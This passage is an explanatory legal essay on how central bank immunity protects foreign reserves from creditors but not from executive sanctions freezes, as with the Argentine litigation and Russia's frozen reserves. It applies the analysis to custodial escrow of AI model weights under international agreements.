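# Central bank immunity, executive sanctions and the legal protection of escrowed AI model weights

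## Foreign reserves, their custodians and the two powers of a host state

Central bank immunity is a rule, found in international law and in the statutes of many countries, that keeps courts from using a foreign central bank's money to pay its debts or those of its government. The rule matters because central banks keep much of their wealth in other countries, where their governments' creditors can try to seize it. In practice, immunity has not stopped the government of the country where the money is held from ordering the institution that holds it to stop paying, as the United States, the European Union, Britain and others did to Russia's central bank in 2022. People who design international agreements on artificial intelligence now face a similar problem. One way to assure a country of access to an advanced AI model is to leave a copy with a custodian, but the custodian will also be subject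 to the government of the country where it is located.

### Why reserves sit abroad

Foreign reserves are the foreign currency, securities and gold that a central bank holds for times when its country needs foreign money. *Functional Categories in External Accounts*, a draft chapter of the International Monetary Fund's manual for recording countries' dealings with the rest of the world, lists their uses. The first is to meet "balance of payments financing needs", meaning to pay for imports and foreign debts when too little money comes into the country. Another is to influence the exchange rate. A central bank that wants to hold up the price of its own currency sells dollars to buy it. The chapter also mentions less tangible purposes, such as keeping up confidence in the economy and giving foreign lenders a basis for lending.

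Central banks generally cannot keep their reserves at home, because the IMF counts an asset other than gold bullion as a reserve only if it is a financial claim on someone outside the country. A dollar account at a commercial bank in the home capital does not qualify, even if the central bank could draw on it quickly. The asset must also be in a currency used freely for international payments, and the central bank must be able to turn it into cash very quickly without moving its price much. Few countries have currencies and markets that meet these conditions, so the world's reserves are concentrated in a few places. Gold bullion counts wherever it is held, including in the central bank's own vault, but the central bank must find a buyer for it before using it to pay for imports.

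The United States is the largest of these places. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has provided services to foreign central banks since 1917, according to *Economic Sanctions and the Law of Central Bank Immunity* (Ostrander, 2023), written by the bank's general counsel. It holds their assets as a custodian and makes payments and investments on their instructions. According to the Federal Reserve's *International Summary Statistics* (2026), the Federal Reserve Banks held about $2.6 trillion of US Treasury securities for foreign official owners in June 2026, along with about $206 billion of securities from US government agencies. Cash deposits came to only $9.5 billion. The roughly 185 million ounces of gold are listed at $7.8 billion, but this uses a book price of $42.22 an ounce, a small fraction of the market price.

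Central banks also use other custodians, including commercial banks and securities depositories such as Euroclear in Belgium. The Federal Reserve put total US liabilities to foreign official institutions at about $7.7 trillion in April 2026, far more than the Federal Reserve Banks hold in custody.

### What the central bank has, and what it can do with it

Suppose a central bank holds $10 billion with a custodian in another country. That country is the host state, meaning the state whose law governs the place where the deposit, or its custodian, is located. If the $10 billion had the same make-up as the foreign official holdings at the Federal Reserve, excluding gold, about $9.2 billion would be Treasury securities, $0.7 billion agency securities and about $33 million cash. People call the whole holding a deposit, which is fine as long as readers remember that most of it is bonds.

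The cash is legally a debt of $33 million, which the custodian must pay when the central bank asks. With the bonds, the issuer owes the money and the custodian only records who is entitled to it. Countries differ on whether the account holder owns the bonds outright or has a lesser right that runs through the custodian. Gold can come closer to ordinary ownership, since a central bank may have title to particular bars in a vault. These differences matter less here than one might expect, because in every case the central bank needs somebody in the host state to act before it can benefit from the asset.

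Suppose a central bank wants to spend $200 million on imported fuel. It instructs its custodian, which sells $200 million of bonds, credits the proceeds to the central bank's cash account, then debits that account and sends the money to the fuel supplier's bank. The transaction consists of changes to records, and the people who make those changes work under the law of the host state. If that law forbids them to carry out the instruction, the central bank cannot make the changes itself.

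A central bank can have title to foreign assets, meaning that it owns them, and use of them, meaning that it can sell, lend, move or pay with them when it wants. It can lose one without the other. The IMF's rules for counting reserves depend on use; title is not enough and, strictly, not always required. An asset "whose use is blocked" no longer counts as a reserve, although its owner has not changed. The same principle applies outside sanctions. When a central bank hands over bonds as security for a cash loan, the bonds remain its assets but generally drop out of its reserves until it gets them back. Conversely, foreign assets legally owned by another domestic institution can count as reserves if a binding arrangement gives the monetary authorities control over them and access on demand. The rules fit the purpose of reserves, since a country cannot pay for imports such as fuel with money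 it cannot spend.

### The creditor and the government

There are two quite different ways in which the central bank might lose the use of its $10 billion.

The host state uses the first power at a creditor's request. Suppose a construction company built a port for the central bank's home state, was never paid, and claims $2 billion. It sues the home state in the host state's courts and wins, but the home state still does not pay. The company finds the central bank's account and can ask the court for an attachment, an order that ties up property to secure a claim or a judgment. If the court grants one over $2 billion of the account, the custodian must hold that sum where it is. The company then asks for execution, the use of a debtor's property, under the court's authority, to satisfy the judgment. The custodian pays the company $2 billion, which leaves the central bank with $8 billion and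 reduces the home state's debts by $2 billion.

The company could go after the central bank even though it was the government that failed to pay for the port. Ostrander notes that creditors with judgments against a foreign government often try to attach the assets of its central bank, which took no part in the original case. They do so because reserves are large, liquid and easy to find, and most other state property is none of these.

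The company faces two kinds of immunity. Jurisdictional immunity protects a state from being sued, so a state that has it need only show that it is immune and need not otherwise defend the case. Immunity from execution prevents a foreign state's property from being attached or used to satisfy a judgment, except in listed cases. It becomes relevant after the creditor has sued and won. Because the two are separate, a state can lose a lawsuit and keep its property. In the example, the company could win a valid judgment for $2 billion and have no means of collecting it from the account. Central banks have especially strong immunity from execution. Brunk (2023), in *Central Bank Immunity, Sanctions, and Sovereign Wealth Funds*, observes that protection for their assets has tended to grow even as the immunity of states in general has shrunk. Host states have their own reasons for offering it. According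 to Ostrander, American legislators in the 1970s worried that central banks would hesitate to leave reserves in the United States if creditors could reach them there, and that seizing reserves could cause serious diplomatic trouble.

The second way requires no creditor or lawsuit. The host state's government issues a blocking order, an executive or legislative act that forbids people in its jurisdiction to deal in named property. The government does not have to instruct the central bank, because it can direct the order at the custodian, which is within its reach. When the central bank sends its usual instruction about the fuel the next morning, the custodian refuses it. This is a freeze, in which the owner keeps title to the property but cannot use it. The central bank still owns all $10 billion, the home state's debts are unchanged, and the money will still be there if the government lifts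 the order.

Confiscation permanently transfers title to the state, while a freeze leaves title with the central bank. If the host state confiscated the account, the $10 billion would belong to the host state, and lifting an order would not bring it back. The central bank might notice little difference on the day itself, because the custodian refuses to pay in both cases, but lawyers give a good deal of weight to who holds title afterwards. Brunk argues that the freezes of Russian central bank assets do not engage immunity at all, since they do not involve judicial power, but that some of the proposals to confiscate those assets would violate it. Not every international lawyer agrees that the freezes fall outside immunity. Still, a rule that only limits what courts may do for creditors would not help a central bank whose account was frozen.

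Inviolability, which embassies have, is a stronger protection than immunity from execution. It bars interference by any organ of the host state, including its police and ministers as well as its courts. A judge who handed an embassy building to a creditor would breach both protections. A minister who sent police into the building without the ambassador's consent would breach only inviolability, because no creditor or judgment would be involved. An ordinary reserve account has only immunity from execution, though the word "immunity" might lead its owner to suppose that it had something like inviolability.

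### Model weights and escrow

Model weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that an AI model learns in training and that determine what it does. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without help from the company that made it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares two ways for a state that does not build the most advanced models to use one. Its people can send requests over the internet to a model that runs elsewhere, or a licensed body inside the country can receive the weights and run the model there. The first is simpler, but the supplier can end it at any time. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the US government cut off global access to the most powerful models of the American company Anthropic in June 2026. This risk matters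 most to a state that has agreed not to build its own models. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a proposal of this kind, in which countries that stop training frontier models (the most capable ones) receive cheap, restricted access to the models of a joint international project and a share of its equity. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that access could draw states into agreements on AI safety, but they also warn that powerful states could use it to coerce weaker ones. Freely downloadable models reduce the problem, but a country may still want the few capabilities that only the best models have.

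Weight escrow is one possible answer. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define an escrow as an arrangement in which an independent third party holds assets on behalf of two or more contracting parties. In a weight escrow, the asset is a copy of a model's weights. The custodian must give a named beneficiary the copy, or access to the model, when agreed conditions are met, for instance when the developer stops serving a country that has kept its side of the bargain. The copy has to be stored somewhere, and probably in very few places, since anyone who stole it would have the whole model. (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends keeping weights at a small number of secure sites, but so that inspectors could monitor how people use the model.) Forethought would instead split encrypted weights among the founding members of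 its project, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of those members agreed. It says this would guard against the United States taking sole control. Patell and Guest discuss an escrow of money or computer chips that the United States would forfeit if it broke its promises, and they worry that a country with powerful AI might take its deposit back by force.

Weights differ from reserves in important ways. A custodian can copy them, and a beneficiary that has received them no longer depends on the custodian. Until then, the beneficiary is in much the same position as the central bank, because only the custodian can fulfil its right and the host state's law binds the custodian. A creditor of the AI developer might ask a court there for the developer's assets, including the escrowed copy, or the government might forbid the custodian to release it. A treaty or statute that declared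 the weights "immune" could defeat the creditor completely and still leave the government free to act, so the first question about any such protection, for money or for weights, is whom it protects against.

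## How immunity stops a creditor from reaching a central bank's deposit

The construction company in the earlier example has a $2 billion judgment and a debtor that will not pay. If the central bank's $10 billion is in New York, whether the company can collect from it depends on the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, the federal law that governs when people can sue a foreign state in American courts and when those courts can seize its property. Argentina's creditors spent years trying to reach a similar deposit, and their failure shows how the Act's rule for central banks works.

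### Winning a judgment and finding the money

Suing a foreign state is now easier than executing a judgment against its property. For much of its history the United States gave foreign states absolute immunity, so nobody could sue one without its consent. In 1952 the State Department adopted the restrictive theory, under which a state is immune for its sovereign acts but not its commercial ones, and Congress largely wrote this theory into the 1976 Act. Any private customer might hire a builder, so the company would probably get past jurisdictional immunity when a government does the same. The law on execution changed later. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, submitted to the Supreme Court in the Argentine case, the traditional view before the Act was still that a foreign state's property was absolutely immune from execution.

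Argentina stopped paying more than $80 billion of foreign debt in December 2001. Most bondholders eventually swapped their bonds for new ones, generally on worse terms, but two investment funds, NML Capital and EM Ltd., refused and sued. Argentina could not plead immunity from suit because it had promised in the bond documents not to. The funds held unpaid judgments for nearly $2.4 billion by 2011, when the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, decided *NML Capital, Ltd. v. Banco Central de la República Argentina*.

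Under section 1610(c) of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to the immunity from attachment or execution*, a creditor can seize a state's property only after a court has found that a reasonable time has passed since the judgment and has ordered the seizure. The creditor must also find assets to seize. In 2010 NML subpoenaed Bank of America and Banco de la Nación Argentina, a state-owned commercial bank, for records of any accounts that Argentina might have. Argentina objected that the Act protected its assets. According to JURIST's *Second Circuit rejects Argentina sovereign immunity argument, upholds judgments* (2012), the court held that the order for these records did not infringe Argentina's immunity because it sought only information and was addressed to banks. A creditor may therefore learn a good deal about a state's accounts before a court rules that it cannot seize the money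 in them.

### How the American sections fit together

Suppose the company first finds a small account in the name of the home state's transport ministry, which uses it to buy machinery in the United States. Under section 1609, a foreign state's property in the United States is immune unless a later section makes an exception. Section 1610(a) makes an exception if the state uses the property for a commercial activity in the United States and the case fits one of seven descriptions. For example, the state may have waived its immunity, which it can do by implication, or the judgment may confirm an arbitration award. If the home state had waived its immunity in the construction contract, the company could probably take the ministry's account.

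If the same money is in an account in the central bank's name, section 1611(b)(1) applies "notwithstanding" section 1610, so it overrides every exception in that section. Property that a foreign central bank or other monetary authority holds "for its own account" is immune unless the bank or its parent government has explicitly waived immunity from execution or from attachment in aid of execution.

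Showing that the central bank, too, was using the money commercially would not help the company. A federal trial court in New York explained why in *Weston Compagnie v. La Republica Del Ecuador* (1993), in a passage the Second Circuit later quoted. Section 1610(a) lets creditors reach only property in commercial use, and section 1609 already makes everything else immune. If commercial use ended a central bank's special protection, that protection would cover only property that was safe without it.

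### Argentina's $105 million

In September 2001 Argentina's central bank had $4.2 billion at the New York Fed and $10.2 billion at commercial banks in the United States. It spent billions defending the peso and moved most of the rest to places it considered safer, such as the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland, a bank for central banks. Deposits there are protected from attachment by treaty, and Argentina's central bank moved about $2.1 billion there in the last three months of 2005. When the two funds went to court on December 30 of that year, about $105 million was left at the New York Fed.

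The funds had judgments against Argentina, not the Banco Central, so they had to show that the money belonged to Argentina. In December 2005, President Néstor Kirchner had issued two decrees authorising the use of surplus reserves to repay the country's $9.8 billion debt to the IMF. The funds first argued that these decrees had made the reserves the government's property. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in 2007. The decrees showed that the government could control the central bank, but the account was still in the bank's name, and New York law presumes that money in an account belongs to the account holder.

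In the same ruling, the court hinted at a better argument, and the funds adopted it. In *Bancec*, a 1983 case about a Cuban state bank, the Supreme Court had held that courts may disregard the legal separation between a state and a body it owns when the state controls the body so extensively that it is merely the state's agent, or when respecting the separation would lead to fraud or injustice. The funds now argued that Argentina and the Banco Central were one. They had decent evidence. The bank had issued pesos to buy billions of dollars and had then used dollars to pay the government's debt to the IMF, although under its charter it took no orders from the government on monetary policy. The president had also removed the bank's governor for opposing a plan to pay government debts out of reserves. In 2010 the trial judge, Thomas Griesa, agreed with the funds. Treating the bank as Argentina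 made the $105 million Argentina's property, so Argentina's waiver covered it and the funds could attach it.

The Second Circuit overturned his orders without deciding whether he was right about control, because it thought the answer made no difference. Section 1611(b)(1) makes "the property of a foreign state" immune if it is also the property of a central bank, so Congress evidently expected that the same money might belong to both. Proving that the reserves were Argentina's therefore did not take them outside the section. This argument is hard to answer, and the history supports it. Most central banks were under close government control when Congress passed the Act in 1976, so a rule protecting only independent ones would have exposed a large share of the foreign reserves in the United States. Argentina's lawyers also pointed out that, by some calculations from a ranking the funds had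 put in evidence, the Banco Central was more independent than the Federal Reserve or the Bank of England.

The funds also lost on the question of control. In *EM Ltd. v. Banco Central de la República Argentina* (2015), the Second Circuit held that the bank was not Argentina's alter ego, or second self. As the law firm Caplin & Drysdale explained in *Second Circuit determines that Argentine central bank is not alter ego* (2016), the holders of $2.4 billion in judgments therefore still could not collect from the bank's money in New York.

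### What "for its own account" means

In 2011 the Second Circuit also had to decide what it means for a central bank to hold property for its own account. The funds argued that the bank must hold the property for its own profit or advantage, which would exclude money it spent on the government's debts. The court found this unworkable because a central bank works for the state, and no judge could separate the interests of the two. The Banco Central's charter, for example, required it to give the government its profits above a certain level. The Banco Central proposed asking whether it used the money for central banking, and the New York Fed suggested looking at whose name was on the account.

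The court combined these last two tests. If an account is in a central bank's name, judges must presume it is immune. A creditor can rebut the presumption by showing "with specificity" that the bank is not using the money for central banking functions as normally understood. It makes no difference whether the use is also commercial.

The funds could not have met this test. About $99 million of the deposit came from activities of a kind the court called "paradigmatic central banking functions". The Banco Central had bought $35 million to manage the value of the peso, about $63 million was passing to or from the dollar reserves that Argentine banks kept with it, and $1.2 million came from an exchange rule for exporters.

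Later courts have applied the test generously. Brunk describes a 2019 case in which Nigeria's central bank had used an account at JPMorgan to pay for military equipment, university tuition and lawyers. The court held that acting as the government's banker, including paying some of its commercial debts, was a standard central banking function. On that view, the transport ministry's money for machinery might well become immune if the central bank made the payments. The congressional committee that reported on the 1976 Act meant to exclude from immunity money used "solely" to pay for the commercial dealings of foreign states or other bodies, and it is unclear how much of that exclusion survives.

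### Giving up the immunity

A state can waive all this protection in advance. Argentina's bonds contained a broad waiver for "the Republic or any of its revenues, assets or property". Judge Griesa accepted that these words did not waive the Banco Central's own immunity, but he treated the money as Argentina's and therefore covered by the waiver. The Second Circuit held that the waiver was not clear enough to cover the reserves, because it mentioned neither the Banco Central nor state agencies in general. The court contrasted it with a Nicaraguan waiver that covered "the Republic or any Governmental Agency".

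A parent government can waive its central bank's immunity without the bank's signature, but a lender that wants recourse to reserves would be wise to have the document name the bank. The waiver must be explicit. An implied waiver, which a state might make by appearing in court without raising its immunity, can expose the state's ordinary property but not its central bank's. The Department of Justice explained the difference by the need for certainty, because a central bank might keep its money elsewhere if a judge could later find a waiver in its government's conduct.

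The waiver must also cover the right stage of the case. Section 1611(b)(1) permits waivers for execution and for attachment in aid of execution, both of which come after judgment. In the Ecuador case, the central bank did not contest that it had waived immunity from attachment before judgment, but it still relied on section 1611(b)(1), which the court described as subject to waiver for attachment after judgment. A state can withdraw an effective waiver only according to the waiver's own terms.

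### Why the protection is so broad

Ostrander cites the stability of the international financial system as a reason for the immunity, alongside Congress's wish to keep reserves in the country and avoid diplomatic quarrels. At the end of 2009, during the Argentine litigation, about 250 foreign central banks and monetary authorities held nearly $3 trillion in accounts at the New York Fed, more than half of the world's dollar reserves. The Treasury securities in those accounts made up about 30 percent of the marketable debt of the United States. Because the government borrows so much from foreign central banks, it has an interest in assuring them that their reserves are safe.

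Some evidence suggests that central banks respond to the risk of attachment. An official of Argentina's Banco Central testified that it had moved reserves to Switzerland partly because American courts had attached its money before. Those attachments were temporary, and the courts had vacated them by 1999, but the bank moved the reserves anyway. He added that an attachment of any large part of the reserves would have brought down the peso and affected the whole country. That is a reason to protect reserves even when the government deserves no sympathy. However, Argentina was in default and creditors were looking for its money, and a central bank without such creditors might not have moved anything.

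This policy can leave creditors with judgments they cannot collect. Judge Griesa complained that Argentina had offered them a path to judgments but "nothing approaching an accessible path to payment enforcement", and the Second Circuit said that it shared his irritation. The Department of Justice observed that the funds had not identified any case in which a creditor with a judgment against a state had attached or executed against property that the state's central bank was using for central banking. Congress can make exceptions, as it did in 2012 when it opened certain assets of Iran's central bank to people with terrorism-related judgments (Wuerth, now Brunk, *Sovereign Immunity of Foreign Central Bank Assets*).

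### Britain, the United Nations and China

British law is simpler. Courts may allow execution against property that a foreign state uses or intends to use for commercial purposes, but section 14(4) of the *State Immunity Act 1978* requires them to treat the property of a central bank or other monetary authority as never being in commercial use. A creditor therefore cannot defeat the immunity by proving what the bank does with the money. It might argue that the property is not the central bank's, since the protection depends on the bank having a qualifying interest in it, according to a Council of Europe summary of a British ruling.

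British ministers can also restrict the immunity itself if a foreign state gives Britain less immunity than the Act gives that state. Section 15 lets them do this by Order in Council, a form of executive legislation that either house of Parliament can annul. Wuerth surveyed practice in Europe, China, Russia, Japan and elsewhere, and found trends towards both stronger protection for central banks and explicit conditions of reciprocity.

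The United Nations adopted the Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property in 2004. Article 19 permits execution after judgment if the state has consented, if it has set property aside to pay the claim, or if the property is in the forum state and in use for something "other than government non-commercial purposes", which lawyers usually shorten to commercial use. Article 21 lists kinds of property that courts may not treat as being in commercial use, including, in paragraph 1(c), "property of the central bank or other monetary authority of the State". The convention needs 30 ratifications to enter into force and had 23 in September 2024, according to *Shifting goalposts in the enforcement against sovereigns* (Boschma, 2024). National courts cite it anyway as evidence of customary international law, although lawyers dispute whether every item in Article 21 reflects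 custom.

China has had a separate law on the property of foreign central banks since 2005. Its title refers to immunity from judicial compulsory measures, which shows that the law deals with what courts may do.

### Investment funds that a central bank runs

Protecting all the property a central bank manages becomes odder as the bank manages more. Some governments have their central bank run a sovereign wealth fund, a state investment fund that often gets its money from oil or other natural resources. Creditors have pursued one such fund, Kazakhstan's National Fund, in several countries. One creditor with an arbitration award of about $9.95 million pursued the fund's cash and securities in London. In 2005, Mr Justice Aikens of the High Court held that these assets were immune because the central bank managed them. Under section 14(4), it did not matter that the fund was investing for profit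 much as a private investor would.

Courts in Sweden and Belgium have since decided differently. Moldovan investors had won an award of about $500 million against Kazakhstan because it broke an energy investment treaty, and they attached National Fund assets in both countries. The fund has a stabilisation portfolio, from which the government can draw quickly to steady the economy, and a savings portfolio, which takes more risk for higher long-term profits. The Swedish Supreme Court held in November 2021 that central bank immunity did not cover the savings portfolio, because the portfolio was not clearly connected with monetary policy.

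A lower Swedish court had concluded the opposite, that use was irrelevant, from the wording of Article 21. The article protects military property, for example, according to its character or use, but the item on central banks does not mention use. Brunk, who was an expert in the case, answers that this item is worded differently because it is the only one on the list that depends on who owns or controls the property. She adds that the phrase "or other monetary authority" shows that the item is about what an institution does rather than what it is called. These points explain the wording but do not quite prove that use matters. Her stronger argument is that central bank property has special protection because of its role in monetary policy, and that a state should not be able to put any asset out of creditors' reach by having its central bank look after it.

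Brunk admits that her test, which is based on function, is less predictable than a rule that covers everything a central bank holds. The Department of Justice had warned in the Argentine case that uncertainty about immunity could lead governments to withdraw reserves. Brunk would limit the problem by presuming immunity and reading central banking functions broadly, as American courts do. The Swedish court seems to have made Kazakhstan prove that the assets were connected with monetary policy, though perhaps only because they were in an ordinary long-term investment portfolio.

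The Brussels Court of Appeal had already refused immunity in June 2021, in a case about some $542 million of the fund's assets. It reasoned that a state always pursues public purposes in the long run, so judges should look at the money's current purpose, and that investing to maximise returns is a commercial purpose. Brunk thinks commercial use is the wrong test for central bank property, for the same reason the court in the Ecuador case gave. The investors still collected nothing in Belgium, because the Brussels court refused later that year to recognise their award.

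Property that loses central bank immunity still has the ordinary immunity of state property, but the strength of that protection varies from country to country. Sweden's Supreme Court required a concrete sovereign purpose, and held that it was not enough that the state might one day spend the savings on government activities or leave them to future generations. The Dutch Supreme Court gave Kazakhstan much more protection in 2020, after the same investors attached shares that Samruk-Kazyna, another of its wealth funds, held in a Dutch company. The court presumed that the shares were immune and required the creditors to establish that their purpose was not public. Boschma, who works for a company that finances claims against states, argues that Dutch courts have made this burden impossible to meet, because the state can always say that it may later use the proceeds for public purposes.

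The Swedish and Belgian rulings would not help the port builder reach the $10 billion in New York, because that money is an ordinary reserve holding. They might help if the central bank also managed a stock portfolio for the government and kept some of it in Stockholm.

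## How a blocking order freezes the same deposit

The port builder could not use its $2 billion judgment to reach the central bank's money in New York. Within a day, the United States government could stop the central bank from using any of its $10 billion, without a judgment or a lawsuit. It did this to Russia's central bank in 2022. On 28 February, four days after Russian forces invaded Ukraine, the United States, the European Union, Britain and other allies announced bans on dealing with the bank. The bans immobilised about €300 billion of reserves. About €210 billion was in the EU, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU's Article 122 was never meant to fund wars* (2025), and most of that was at Euroclear in Belgium.

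### The American emergency power

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad and endangers the country's security, foreign policy or economy. He does not need approval from Congress or a judge, but under the National Emergencies Act he must send the declaration to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

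Section 1702 of the Act then gives the president powers over property in which a foreign country or its nationals have any interest. The Supreme Court of the United States, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), counted nine verbs in the main list of powers. The president may "investigate", "regulate", "direct and compel", "nullify", "void", "prevent or prohibit" dealings in the property, or "block" them during an investigation. These dealings include holding, using, transferring and withdrawing the property, and exercising any right over it. Another paragraph of the section, as published by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), covers foreign exchange and payments through banks.

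These words cover every step the central bank must take to buy its $200 million of fuel. Selling the bonds is a dealing in property, debiting the account is a withdrawal, and paying the supplier's bank is a transfer. The verb "block" applies only during an investigation, so a lasting freeze relies on "prevent or prohibit".

The president's power to confiscate is much narrower. Ostrander notes that the Act allows confiscation only while the United States is fighting an armed conflict, or after a foreign state or foreign citizens have attacked it. He concluded in 2023 that the government could keep Russia's reserves out of reach for a long time but probably could not take them. In April 2024, Congress passed the REPO for Ukrainians Act, which allowed the president to confiscate Russian state assets. The need for a new statute confirms that the freeze had left title with Russia's central bank.

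### What the tariff ruling changed

In *Learning Resources*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Act did not authorize President Trump's tariffs. He had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and had relied on the power to "regulate" importation to tax imports from nearly every country.

The ruling's reasoning supports, rather than weakens, the power to freeze a central bank's reserves. The majority's main point was that Congress had listed specific powers and that tariffs were not among them. The list does include prohibiting transactions, which Chief Justice John Roberts gave as an example of what the nine verbs are for, citing a 1995 order against people who threatened the Middle East peace process. He thought tariffs "different in kind, not degree" from the listed powers because they raise money from American importers.

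The case did not test a freeze, so these remarks are not a ruling that any particular freeze is lawful. Roberts and two other justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims a power of great economic importance must show that Congress clearly granted it, and they refused to exempt emergency statutes. A freeze of hundreds of billions of dollars is certainly important, but a president defending one could point to the words "prohibit" and "transfer" in the statute, which has no comparable wording for tariffs.

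### A full block and a transaction ban

When Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States already had the legal framework for a freeze. Brunk (2022), in *Does Foreign Sovereign Immunity Apply to Sanctions on Central Banks?*, traces it to Executive Order 14024, which President Biden signed on 15 April 2021. The order provides for blocking property so that nobody may transfer, pay, export, withdraw or otherwise deal in it. In February 2022 OFAC therefore needed only to consult the State Department and issue a directive under the order.

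OFAC can block all property that listed people and institutions have in the United States or in the hands of a US person, or it can prohibit particular kinds of transaction with them. In a full block, according to OFAC, the owner keeps title, but nobody may exercise the usual powers of ownership without OFAC's permission.

OFAC's *Directive 4 (As Amended) Under Executive Order 14024* forbids US persons to take part in "any transaction involving" Russia's central bank, National Wealth Fund or finance ministry, expressly including transferring assets to them and exchanging currency for them. Other activities involving their property remain lawful unless another rule forbids them. Ostrander, whose institution had to apply the directive, describes it as "not a full block or asset freeze", but adds that it effectively keeps the central bank's assets from moving because the New York Fed may not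 carry out the bank's instructions.

A full block and a transaction ban have nearly the same effect on reserves. A full block attaches to the $10 billion itself, and the custodian must hold the money whether or not the central bank sends an instruction. A transaction ban only forbids the custodian to deal with the central bank. But the central bank cannot sell a bond or send a dollar without the custodian, so the fuel payment fails under either method.

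The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 lets people with certain terrorism judgments collect from a debtor's "blocked assets", and central bank immunity does not stop them. In 2016 a federal court in New York relied on the Act to order the handover of money that Sudan's central bank held at the New York Fed. The Second Circuit treats assets as blocked only if the government has prohibited every kind of transfer. A full block might therefore expose a central bank to creditors it could still resist under a narrower ban.

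After the Taliban took power in August 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held in New York. On 11 February 2022 President Biden blocked all of the bank's property in the United States by executive order. He named the humanitarian crisis in Afghanistan as the threat to American security and foreign policy, which suggests that the Act's threshold is not hard to meet. The same day, OFAC licensed the New York Fed to transfer $3.5 billion, which later went to a new fund in Switzerland for the benefit of the Afghan people.

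Two people whom the State Department had certified as having authority over the account gave the instruction for the Afghan transfer, and no judge ordered it. Brunk describes a similar step in Venezuela's case, where the United States froze the central bank's assets and then gave the opposition leader Juan Guaidó control over them. A freeze does not transfer title, but a government that also decides who may act for the owner can get the money moved without confiscating it.

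### What the custodian must do

OFAC can impose restrictions without serving papers on each custodian. On 28 February 2022, it put the three Russian institutions on a public list of parties subject to restrictions short of full blocking (OFAC, 2022). The central bank's entry in OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* includes its Russian registration and tax numbers, which help banks identify it. Directive 4 took effect immediately, according to the Federal Register (2022), which did not print it until 31 May.

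From then on, an American custodian had to refuse the bank's instructions and report to the government. Anyone holding fully blocked property must report it to OFAC within ten business days. A narrower ban may leave no blocked property to report, but OFAC's *Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions*, guidance on earlier directives against Russia, sets the same deadline for reporting transactions a bank has rejected.

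On 19 May 2023, OFAC also required US persons holding property in which the central bank had any interest to report its nature, location and value by 18 June, and again by 30 June each year. Thompson Hine's *OFAC Amends Russia-Related Directive 4 Regarding Transactions with Russian Federation Central Bank* (2023) explains that the aim was to map the assets completely and keep them immobilised "until Russia pays for the damage it has caused to Ukraine".

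The penalties give a custodian little reason to take the central bank's side. Under section 1705 of the Act, the maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. For the $200 million fuel payment, the maximum would be $400 million. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

The freeze takes effect without a judge. The president declares an emergency, OFAC issues a directive and the custodian complies. A judge might become involved later if somebody challenged the order or the government prosecuted a custodian for breaking it.

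### Licences and release in the United States

OFAC can make exceptions to its prohibitions. A general licence permits a type of transaction for everyone who meets its terms, while a specific licence permits a particular applicant to carry out a particular transaction. In July 2026, OFAC (2026) listed four general licences that applied to Directive 4. One lets American companies in Russia pay ordinary taxes and import duties. Two cover civil nuclear energy, including the Paks II power plant in Hungary. The fourth covers transactions in which one of the Russian institutions acts only as the operator of a clearing and settlement system.

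The last of these licences leaves the freeze in place, since it does not permit any transfer of assets to or from the central bank, or any debit to its account at an American financial institution. A company that has to pay an "exit tax" to leave Russia also needs a specific licence, because OFAC believes these payments involve the three institutions. The company must tell OFAC, among other things, how much the tax is, how much tax it would pay if it stayed, and what would happen to its employees if it did not pay. OFAC decides each case separately.

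The freeze can last a very long time. A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents usually do. Roberts noted in the tariff case that dozens of emergencies under the Act were still in force, including the first, which President Carter declared in 1979 over the hostage crisis in Iran. The money may stay frozen even after an emergency ends, because section 1706 of the Act lets the president keep some prohibitions on foreign property if he decides that claims involving the country make this necessary.

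The president can also end a freeze early by revoking the order, and OFAC can do so by withdrawing its directive, unless Congress has restricted them. In 2023, Ostrander described the bill that became the REPO for Ukrainians Act as prohibiting the release of frozen funds until Russia withdrew from Ukraine and agreed to pay compensation.

### The European ban of 2022

The European Union reached the same result by amending an existing regulation on economic sanctions against Russia, Regulation 833/2014, which dated from Russia's first attack on Ukraine. On 28 February 2022 the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member governments, changed Article 5a to prohibit transactions related to managing the reserves and assets of Russia's central bank. National authorities could grant exemptions. Britain forbade its nationals to provide financial services to the bank, including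 services relating to its reserves.

Article 5a, like Directive 4, bans transactions. A regulation is directly binding throughout the EU, so Euroclear had to obey the ban without a Belgian court order. Custodians also had to report the bank's assets to their national authorities and to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

The ban's weakness was that it expired unless all 27 EU governments agreed to renew it every six months. Sanctions are part of EU foreign policy, on which each government generally has a veto. If one government had refused, the legal basis for the freeze would have lapsed and the central bank could have demanded its money. The risk became more urgent in 2025, when the EU was discussing a "reparations loan" to Ukraine that would use the immobilised assets. Mayer Brown's *EU Fast-Tracks New Russia and Belarus Sanctions* (2025) reports concern that a veto would force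 the EU to return the assets to Russia.

### The December 2025 regulation

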